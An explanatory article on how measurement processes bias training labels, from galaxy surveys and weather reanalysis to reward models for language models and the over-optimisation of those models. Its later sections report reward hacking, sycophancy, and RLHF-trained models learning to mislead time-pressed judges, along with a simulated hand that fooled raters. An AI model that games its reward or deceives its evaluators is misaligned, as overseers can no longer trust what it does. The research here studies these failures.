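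To remove this selection, the team trained a classifier to predict the share of volunteers who would call a galaxy a spiral. They gave it colours, shape measurements and descriptions of the arms, but nothing that revealed direction. As a check, they trained 45 versions to predict direction from the same kinds of input, and all of them scored close to 50%. They used a separate program to classify direction, and when they mirrored 29,250 images, its output reversed for all but five.

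The table shows the results for galaxies with a spiral share above one half.

| Who selected the spirals | Who judged the direction | S-shaped | Z-shaped | Excess of S, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 25,625 | 24,572 | 4.7 |
| Volunteers | Program | 25,417 | 24,780 | 2.8 |
| Classifier | Volunteers | 19,829 | 19,743 | 0.4 |
| Classifier | Program | 19,800 | 19,772 | 0.1 |

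The excess nearly disappeared when the classifier chose the galaxies, even when volunteers still judged the direction. The smaller sample can't explain this, because an excess of the original proportion would still have been clear. In the second row, the program reduced the excess among the volunteers' spirals by more than a few random disagreements would, so volunteers may also have had a slight bias in judging direction, although the lower rows show no sign of one.

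The classifier was trained on the same biased votes but did not learn the bias, because the error depended on direction, which the classifier could not detect. For this model, the error was therefore random. Developers can use this method when they know what an error depends on and can remove every trace of that factor from the input. Both conditions held for galaxies, but they would be much harder to meet if the error depended on the length of an essay.

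### Weather records that contain a forecast

Nobody has a complete record of past weather. Balloons and weather stations cover only some places, and satellites measure radiation, from which scientists infer temperature and humidity. Most learned forecasting systems therefore train on a reanalysis, which blends observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. The usual choice is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives hourly estimates from 1940 onward on a grid with points about 31 km apart.

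To make a reanalysis, software runs a short forecast with the physical model and then adjusts it towards the observations. For a single temperature, the adjustment is

estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

where K is the variance of the forecast's error divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's error variances. Suppose the forecast is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 °C reads 13 °C. K is then 1/5, and the estimate is 10.6 °C. If the physical model always runs 2 °C too warm at that spot and the software doesn't know it, 1.6 °C of the error remains in the estimate. Where there are no observations nearby, all of it remains. Standard geometry has a similar effect on protein structures when the diffraction data are weak.

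GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of the ERA5 reanalysis. ECMWF's own learned system, in regular use since February 2025, was also trained largely on ERA5. Developers commonly test these systems on later years of ERA5, which contain the same errors as the training data.

ERA5 can give a model being tested information from after the forecast's start time. Its estimate for midnight (Universal Time) uses observations from up to nine hours later, while its estimate for 6 am uses observations from only up to three hours later. GraphCast's developers started their test forecasts at 6 am and 6 pm so that the model would not have this advantage over a conventional forecast.

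Tropical cyclones provide the clearest evidence of inherited error. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the narrow ring of strongest wind, so it underestimates the strength of intense storms. In a 2025 study, DeMaria and colleagues tested four learned systems on northern-hemisphere cyclones from 2023. The systems predicted the storms' paths about as well as the best conventional models. But their errors in wind speed were larger than those of a basic statistical forecast, and they almost always predicted that storms would weaken, especially in the first day.

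The labels may not be the only cause, because a system trained on squared error predicts an average, and averaging over several possible positions of a storm flattens its peak winds. In 2025 Google DeepMind released a cyclone model trained both on reanalysis and on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. In the company's tests, the model's average error in wind speed was lower than that of a leading American physical model. This suggests that better labels helped, but the new model also generates many possible outcomes instead of one average, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels. The storm database also has a measurement process, since experts estimate many of its wind speeds from satellite pictures.

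In another 2025 experiment, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all cyclones of Category 3 and above from a learned forecasting system's training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms. It could not forecast them accurately, although its accuracy on global weather was about the same as with the full data. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the system kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it applied what it had learned from storms elsewhere. A system trained on too few extreme storms can therefore forecast them poorly without this showing in its average accuracy.

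Some newer systems forecast the weather directly from raw observations. Aardvark Weather, which researchers from Cambridge and elsewhere described in *Nature* in 2025, beat an operational physical model on several variables, though much of its training still used the ERA5 reanalysis as a target. ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP trains and runs on observations alone, and its developers reported useful forecasts up to five days ahead.

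A system like GraphDOP can't inherit the physical model's errors, but its labels are instrument readings, and satellite instruments have calibration errors that can drift. Reanalysis software estimates and removes many of these errors by comparing satellites with the physical model and with more trusted instruments, such as weather balloons. Without that step, the network may learn to predict each satellite's faults. Training on many instruments at once could still lead the network to learn about the weather itself, because the weather affects all of them while most faults affect only one. In a 2025 follow-up, ECMWF researchers reported evidence that GraphDOP had developed an internal representation of the atmosphere's state.

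### When learning the process helps

In all four fields, human judgment or an existing model had shaped the records before any network trained on them, and more records of the same kind would have had the same problem. Researchers found the problem by using data that the usual process had not produced, such as randomly chosen experiments or mirrored images of galaxies.

Learning the measurement process was often still useful. The hour of a blood test helped predict survival because it reflected a doctor's assessment, much of which appears nowhere else in the record. Agniel and colleagues found that combining timing with results gave the best predictions for 127 of their 210 tests. A model of medical costs is the right tool for an insurer setting a budget. A chemist probably already has a popular solvent on the shelf, and a reanalysis gives forecasters usable estimates for stretches of ocean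 without thermometers. The exception is the volunteers' preference for S-shaped galaxies, from which astronomers learned nothing about galaxies.

These benefits last only while the process works as it did in the training data. Many hospitals draw blood early in the morning so results are ready for the doctors' rounds. If a hospital extended this routine to every patient, a 4 am test would no longer indicate that a doctor was worried. The same would happen if doctors began ordering tests based on a model's output.

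## Reward models and the habits of raters

When people rate a language model's answers, the measurement process consists of a person, some instructions and usually two answers on a screen. The rater's choice depends partly on which answer is better, but also on how much time she has, what she knows about the subject, and how the answers look and sound.

A reward model is given the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater. For training, an influence on the rating is therefore systematic if the prompt or the answer predicts its effect.

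| What affects the rating | Random or systematic for a reward model |
|---|---|
| Limited time | Random if raters slip or guess; systematic if they save time by judging appearance |
| Limited knowledge | Random if raters guess; systematic if some kinds of wrong answer are more convincing |
| Length and formatting | Systematic |
| Confident tone | Systematic |
| Agreement with the rater's own views | Random where raters' views cancel out; systematic where most raters lean the same way, or where the prompt reveals the view |

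The last row depends on who wrote the prompt. If a rater wrote the question herself and stated an opinion in it, a reward model can learn that answers which agree with the opinion tend to win. If she is judging answers to a stranger's question, the input doesn't include her politics.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how well response length predicts the labels in three datasets and the scores of reward models trained on them. In WebGPT, human raters labelled answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, a collection of technical questions from a website, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD has no raters, because software prompted a language model to write a better and a worse reply and recorded which was which.

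| Dataset | Labels matched by always picking the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing the training data by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% |

The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one (55.7% of the time), but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Both can be true because a reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would match the raters' 55.7% by scoring the longer answer just 0.23 points higher, and all the differences between its scores would still come from length. A high correlation between score and length therefore shows that the model has learned little besides length, not that raters care a great deal about it.

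To balance the data, the team discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The WebGPT model then did little better than guessing. Some of that loss may come from having fewer examples, but most of what the original model had learned was probably length or something that accompanies it. On Stack, balancing removed nearly all the correlation, and the model still performed well above chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing, so balancing does not guarantee that a model will ignore length.

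Raters choose longer answers about as often in newer data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that picking the longer answer matches 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 57.7% in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbots.

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct solutions of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. The oldest model, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, did no better than chance at telling correct solutions from wrong ones at their normal length, but it usually scored a padded correct solution above a wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers,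 and the models learned this correction as part of the measurement process.

### Confident tone

Most studies of ratings have no better measurement to compare the ratings with. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, made one for factual accuracy. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and then carefully checked 300 examples themselves.

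The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' annotations may be biased, since they knew what they were testing and could recognize the tone of each answer. But simple carelessness by the crowdworkers would not produce this pattern.

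Raters' judgments of one quality also affected their judgments of others. As a check, the team sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly rated it as irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual, even though its facts were still true. In a separate test of what determines overall ratings, refusing to answer lowered the rating far more than a factual error did. Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though some of that correlation may be legitimate, since writers who know a subject usually have good reason to sound sure.

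Current reward models also favour confident answers. *One Bias After Another* put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and reasoning questions. Adding this hedge to the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A reader might reasonably prefer a correct answer without the hedge, but all five models also tended to score wrong answers higher without it. This would reward a language model for not expressing uncertainty when it should.

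### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this behavior in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

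This simple model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, making it about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and being truthful also helped a reply win.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic replies, because the team had used a similar reward model to pick each one as the best of 4,096, while the plain corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic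 reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They made mistakes because they lacked the knowledge to tell a good argument from a merely convincing one, not because they wanted to hear that they were right, since they did not hold the misconceptions themselves. The subject of the question predicts when such mistakes will happen.

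A larger study complicates the idea that raters simply like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply endorsed it. Its verdicts matched people's about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply won than lost.

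| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small and partly appropriate, but the last row varies greatly across the three datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The pattern is consistent with people being most forgiving of agreement with their own mistakes. However, the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the replies, so the raters' role may not be the cause.

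Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general even from accurate ratings. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly favour replies that agree with them. To reward agreement only when the user is right, the model has to be able to identify those cases.

Even when a reward model can identify the correct answer, it may favor a wrong one that the user suggests. *One Bias After Another* selected questions on which each reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The OpenAssistant model had the highest rate, but it chose the correct answer only 60% of the time even when the user had suggested it. Its choices apparently changed easily with any change to the prompt, so sycophancy doesn't account for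 all of its 63%. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it favored the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% when the user was wrong.

### Why reward models exaggerate

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues compared raters' choices with reward models' scores on the same answers. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more sycophantic, more list-like or fuller of jargon, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

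The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, so people mildly disliked the changes that the reward model favored. Across all the features, reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, while random choices would disagree 50% of the time. They disagreed most often about jargon and vagueness, in over half of pairs. They disagreed least about lists, because reward models chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often.

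In the training data, answers with some of these features won more often, though not always by much. When only one of two answers used lists, that answer won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

A reward model can be more biased than its raters because it learns the average label for the features it can detect. In ordinary data, answers with technical terms may often show more knowledge of the subject. Raters can reward the knowledge without caring about the terms, but a reward model that can't assess the knowledge will reward the terms instead, much as headings received part of the length bonus in the earlier example. Rewriting removes the link between jargon and knowledge, so people stop choosing the jargon, but the reward model continues to. If this explanation is right, some biases in reward models are not raters' habits, and more careful raters would not remove them.

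Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment can't confirm it, partly because the people who judged the rewritten answers were not the people who labelled the training data. Rewriting may also have made the features more noticeable than they usually are.

### Measuring what a reward model has learned

Instead of testing one bias at a time, SEAL estimates many together. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, divide the features of an answer into target features, which developers want a reward model to learn, and spoiler features, which it may pick up by accident. They fit the equation

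score = α(prompt) + sum of β(feature) × t(feature) + leftover

where *t* is 1 if the answer has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α allows for some prompts getting higher scores than others. Each β, which they call a feature imprint, estimates how many points a feature adds while the other features stay the same.

The team used GPT-4 Turbo to label the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF for 17 spoilers and two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness. They then compared two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second. The imprint of eloquence, a spoiler, was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. Training on human choices therefore moved the scores towards what the developers wanted and made them less dependent on style, although eloquence still affected them.

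An imprint for a spoiler can be too high if the labels for the target features are inaccurate. Suppose eloquent answers tend to be more helpful and GPT-4 Turbo misses some of the helpfulness. The equation will then attribute to eloquence some of the reward that was due to helpfulness. Revel and colleagues found that language models differed somewhat in the labels they gave, so this could have happened. Sharma and colleagues' analysis has the same weakness.

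The trained model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, down from 43% for the untrained one. In 8% of pairs, the untrained model agreed with the human choice but the trained one did not. Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style with the same meaning, and agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive an answer sounded had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

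A reward model that disagrees with a rater is not always wrong. When both reward models disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported that choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% when both agreed with it. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of all pairs, so many of the raters' choices may have been close to arbitrary.

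### Checking raters against a committee

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels in the same Anthropic dataset against eight highly ranked reward models. None of the eight agreed with the human label in 7.1% of comparisons, and only one to three agreed in another 18.7%. Those two groups made up over a quarter of the dataset, and their share was higher for harmlessness (39%) than for helpfulness (21%).

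The committee's votes are also a measurement, and its eight models learned from preference data too. Yeh and colleagues chose them for their high scores on RewardBench, which tests agreement with another set of preferred answers. If all eight models penalised hedging, they would outvote a rater who was right to choose a hedged answer. This could happen because separately developed language models are known to share many of their errors.

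Low agreement also doesn't necessarily mean a label is wrong. If two answers were equally good and eight models voted independently at random, between one and three of them would side with the rater 36% of the time. But all eight would vote against the rater in only 0.4% of cases, so near-ties don't explain the 7.1% as easily, unless the models' errors are strongly related.

Three people re-examined 40 comparisons from each level of agreement to find out what had gone wrong. Unlike the original raters, they could answer that both replies were good or both were bad. They agreed with the original labels more often when more of the committee did. When the whole committee and most of the three reviewers rejected the original label, it was a plain mistake 64% of the time. In one such case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater rejected a reply that suggested a dog bed and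 toys in favor of one that suggested asking the dog.

Most slips like this are probably random, so they do little harm in a large dataset. In the harmlessness data, however, reviewers often judged both replies to be bad, and a forced choice between two bad replies gives little information about what a good one would be. When reviewers disagreed, it was mostly because they had different criteria or standards, or because the question was a matter of taste.

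### Raters who contradict themselves

Another way to check raters is to ask them the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for cases where someone had rated the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. 16.7% of raters' scores for pairs of PluriHarms requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

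Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent PluriHarms raters tended to give lower harm ratings, so the swings in their ratings would not average out as purely random ones would. When the team divided the raters at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

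Label errors from the less consistent raters lower the average rating. A reward model has no information about who supplied each label, so it learns the lower average. If the errors lowered every request's rating by the same amount, the ranking of requests would not change, but some would still fall below the threshold for "harmful".

The 18.6% isn't a count of corrected errors, though. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain at least part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing inconsistent raters would then also remove people who are lenient or who use the whole scale, which changes whose judgment counts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predict who will be inconsistent,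 so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

### Where raters differ from instruments

A thermometer on a sunny wall is wrong because the air has a temperature that doesn't depend on the thermometer. Ratings can be wrong in the same way when they concern facts. The false statements that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed were false whether or not anyone noticed, and the correctness of a padded mathematics solution or a popular misconception doesn't depend on the rater either. Most of the clearest evidence of bias comes from cases like these, where a reference measurement exists, at least in principle.

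When ratings concern values, raters who disagree may all be right about what they want, whereas if two thermometers in the same place disagree, at least one is wrong. If 60% of people want a short answer to some question and 40% want a detailed one, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly scores the short answer 0.41 points higher. A system that always picks the higher score then gives 40% of people the answer they didn't want. Because none of the labels is wrong, collecting more of them only makes the 0.41 more precise.

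Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater could be consistent, so asking them twice would not reveal the difference.

Raters may have no settled opinion on some questions. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations are prominent at the time. One PRISM rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive. An average of the two scores describes the rater's mixed feelings fairly well, but it doesn't estimate a fixed opinion the way an average of repeated readings estimates a temperature. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this case from the ratings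 of "Hello", where the person probably had no opinion at all.

Some habits may be real preferences. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers can be better because they contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled reward models' failures on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. People also chose lists about as often as reward models did, even when the content was nearly the same, and a reader may well find a list easier to use. Whether either preference is a bias depends on what ratings are for. A rater with a minute to choose between two answers may like a list because it is quick to judge, while a user who has to follow the argument may be better off with paragraphs.

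Developers can identify some of the raters' habits by comparing quick ratings with those from people who have more time, more expertise or access to sources. For factual questions, this is much like checking an instrument against a more accurate one. For questions of tact or fairness, the comparison can show that careful judgments differ from hasty ones, but the careful raters may share the same habits.

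## What happens when a system is optimised against a learned measurement

A reward model that makes few mistakes on a random sample of answers can still be a bad guide for training, because developers use it to find or produce the answers with the highest scores. An answer can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it, so overrated answers collect at the top of the ranking. The harder developers select for score, the more the result depends on errors among the top answers, and the less it depends on the average error. Over-optimisation happens when they select so hard that the target quantity falls while the score keeps rising.

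### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and two hypothetical reward models each give scores equal to quality plus bias. The blind-spot model has no bias on 999 answers in 1,000, but it gives the remaining one, a worthless answer with a quality of 0, a score of 10. The noisy model has a small bias on every answer, which is independent of quality and follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

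On held-out data, the blind-spot model looks nearly perfect, with an average error of 0.01 points. It ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the noisy model.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Blind-spot model: average score of its choice | Blind-spot model: average quality of its choice | Noisy model: average quality of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
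| 100 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |

The chance that a batch contains a worthless answer rises from 1% with 10 answers to 63% with 1,000, and the blind-spot model always picks a worthless answer when there is one. Quality peaks at about n = 50, but the score keeps rising throughout the table, so it doesn't show the decline.

The noisy model's choices keep improving, though by less than their scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for bias of this kind:

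expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V(q) / (V(q) + V(b))

V(q) and V(b) are the variances of quality and bias. They are equal in this example, so on average half of any lead in score reflects higher quality. An answer that scores 9 has an expected quality of 7, which is lower than its score but still higher than the expected quality of an answer that scores 8.

### How accurate a score has to be

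Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, John Wentworth argues that the law is about generalisation, not approximation. In his view, a reward model can be slightly wrong without causing much trouble, but it has to be approximately right everywhere.

One version of this claim is easy to prove. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than ε. Then

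quality of chosen answer ≥ its score − ε ≥ score of best answer − ε ≥ quality of best answer − 2ε

The loss is at most 2ε, however many answers there are. The blind-spot model breaks the condition on only one answer in 1,000, but that is enough for the bound to fail.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. Wentworth allows that a score can sometimes be badly wrong about outcomes if it correctly places them near the bottom, since nobody will select them. The noisy model's errors have no upper limit, yet its choices never got worse. A commenter on the dialogue, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, pointed out that unlimited selection on quality plus error can still produce unlimited quality if extreme errors are rarer than extreme quality, and in some cases even if they aren't. Another commenter doubted that this describes real failures. If the score and the quantity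 agree only on familiar inputs, the error isn't independent noise added to quality, and it will probably be large where the score is highest.

Eli Tyre objected to Wentworth's claim with an example from everyday life. At 20, Tyre decided to maximise the number of pages read per day and ended up reading lighter books, none of them unusual. Pages per day was a crude measure of valuable reading even among ordinary books, so the example doesn't contradict Wentworth's condition. It does show that optimising a measure can cause problems long before anything unusual turns up.

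Tyre argued, more hopefully, that because people's concept of happiness is vague, developers don't have to hit a precise point and only need to "bound a volume" of acceptable outcomes. An AI trained on a trillion varied examples might still have a different concept of happiness from a person's, but perhaps only in ways that don't matter. Tyre would not mind if that concept included happy people running as computer emulations, but would be horrified if it included beings that act happy and feel nothing. Enough data might rule out every error of the second kind.

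Wentworth partly agreed. He thought an AI actually aimed at such a concept might turn out all right. The disagreement was about whether training on ratings would give an AI that aim. If raters can't tell people who are happy from people who only look happy, even a trillion ratings won't rule out the bad outcome.

### A simulated hand and some strange summaries

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robots to maximise the reward it predicted. One robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters.

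The fault lay in the rater's view of the scene. The reward model correctly predicted that she would approve. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which improved the measurement without changing the learning method.

OpenAI's early work on summaries had both kinds of fault. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project whose summaries the raters thought good and the researchers thought fairly poor. The earlier model had learned to copy sentences from the text, which the raters liked. For the new project, the researchers trained raters in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their judgments. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

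Because the raters largely agreed with the researchers, the team could examine the reward model separately. They trained a series of language models to summarise Reddit posts, varying the strength of the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. Raters then compared the results with summaries written by the people who had posted them. Light optimisation produced summaries that raters liked better than before. With further optimisation, the raters' approval fell while the reward model's predictions kept rising, until the two were negatively correlated. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

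Raters did not favour summaries containing "pls halp", so this fault was in the reward model. It had been trained on few summaries of that kind, if any, and its scores for them were extrapolations. Stiennon and colleagues used an early version of their reward model for this test, and a better one would presumably have withstood more optimisation. But high average agreement with raters gives little protection against such faults. On news articles, their largest reward model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%), yet the reward models were still biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

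A measure can also stop being useful on a system's output even if the system wasn't trained on that measure. ROUGE, an older score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, it did no better than chance.

### Formulas for over-optimisation

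Paying people to judge thousands of increasingly odd answers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They had a large "gold" reward model, with six billion parameters, label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

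They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n sampling the divergence has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α is the initial rate of improvement for best-of-n, and β determines how soon over-optimisation reverses the improvement. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

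With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. It would fall back to zero only when choosing from about 200 billion. Best-of-*n* is a mild form of optimisation in practice because *d* grows so slowly with *n*. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, since each step starts from the model that the last step produced.

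The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance, whatever their size. Somewhat unexpectedly, a language model of six billion parameters over-optimised no more than one of 1.2 billion, and the KL penalty had no effect beyond that of stopping early, at least with the settings the team used.

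If the proxies had only been noisy, as in the last column of the table above, the gold score would never have turned down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to blind-spot failure, in which optimised answers leave the range the proxy learned from. Their example is a proxy that learns "longer is better" from data where that is true and applies it to answers of any length.

The gold model serves as the rater in this experiment and its scores are correct by definition, so all of the error lies in the model of the rater. Gao and colleagues name this as the study's main limitation, because a real system also has error from the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

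That limitation matters for a common remedy, which is to collect fresh labels during training and refit the reward model. If a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* rounds, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of

β × d × log k

provided α and β stay the same from round to round. Fresh labels correct the reward model where it has misjudged the raters, but they don't correct the raters.

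Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the errors that optimisation could exploit.

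### Raters who become easier to mislead

In a 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues studied how people judge a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning on human-style rewards. The recruited raters had three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, for which correct answers exist.

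After the model was trained, the judges approved more of its answers, but it was no better at the tasks. Although nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone, the judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

The judges were no less capable in the second test, but the answers had changed. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are obvious and half are plausible, and a judge catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the plausible ones. She accepts 40% of wrong answers overall. If training removes most of the obvious ones, so that four-fifths of the remaining errors are plausible, she accepts 58% with the same skill. Raters' error rate measured at the start of a project can therefore be far lower than their error rate at the end.

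This fault lies in the rater. The judges had not supplied the training rewards, so the model had learned to exploit kinds of error that people in a hurry tend to share, rather than just adapting to a few individuals. The time limits were tight, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain with unhurried experts.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time would not have helped the rater who watched the simulated hand. Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues analyse such cases mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume an ideal rater who has stable values, knows that her view is partial and reasons sensibly about what she can't see. They also assume unlimited data, so the reward model predicts her judgements perfectly.

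If *s* is what happened and G(s) is its true value to her, her choices don't reveal G(s). They reveal

G_obs(s) = the average of G over everything she thinks may have happened, given what she saw

Training then maximises apparent value. Call the average amount by which she overrates a system's behaviour its overestimation, and the average amount by which she underrates it its underestimation. Then

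apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Replacing the system that is truly best with the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, barring ties, so apparent value minus true value must increase. This means that overestimation has increased, underestimation has decreased, or both.

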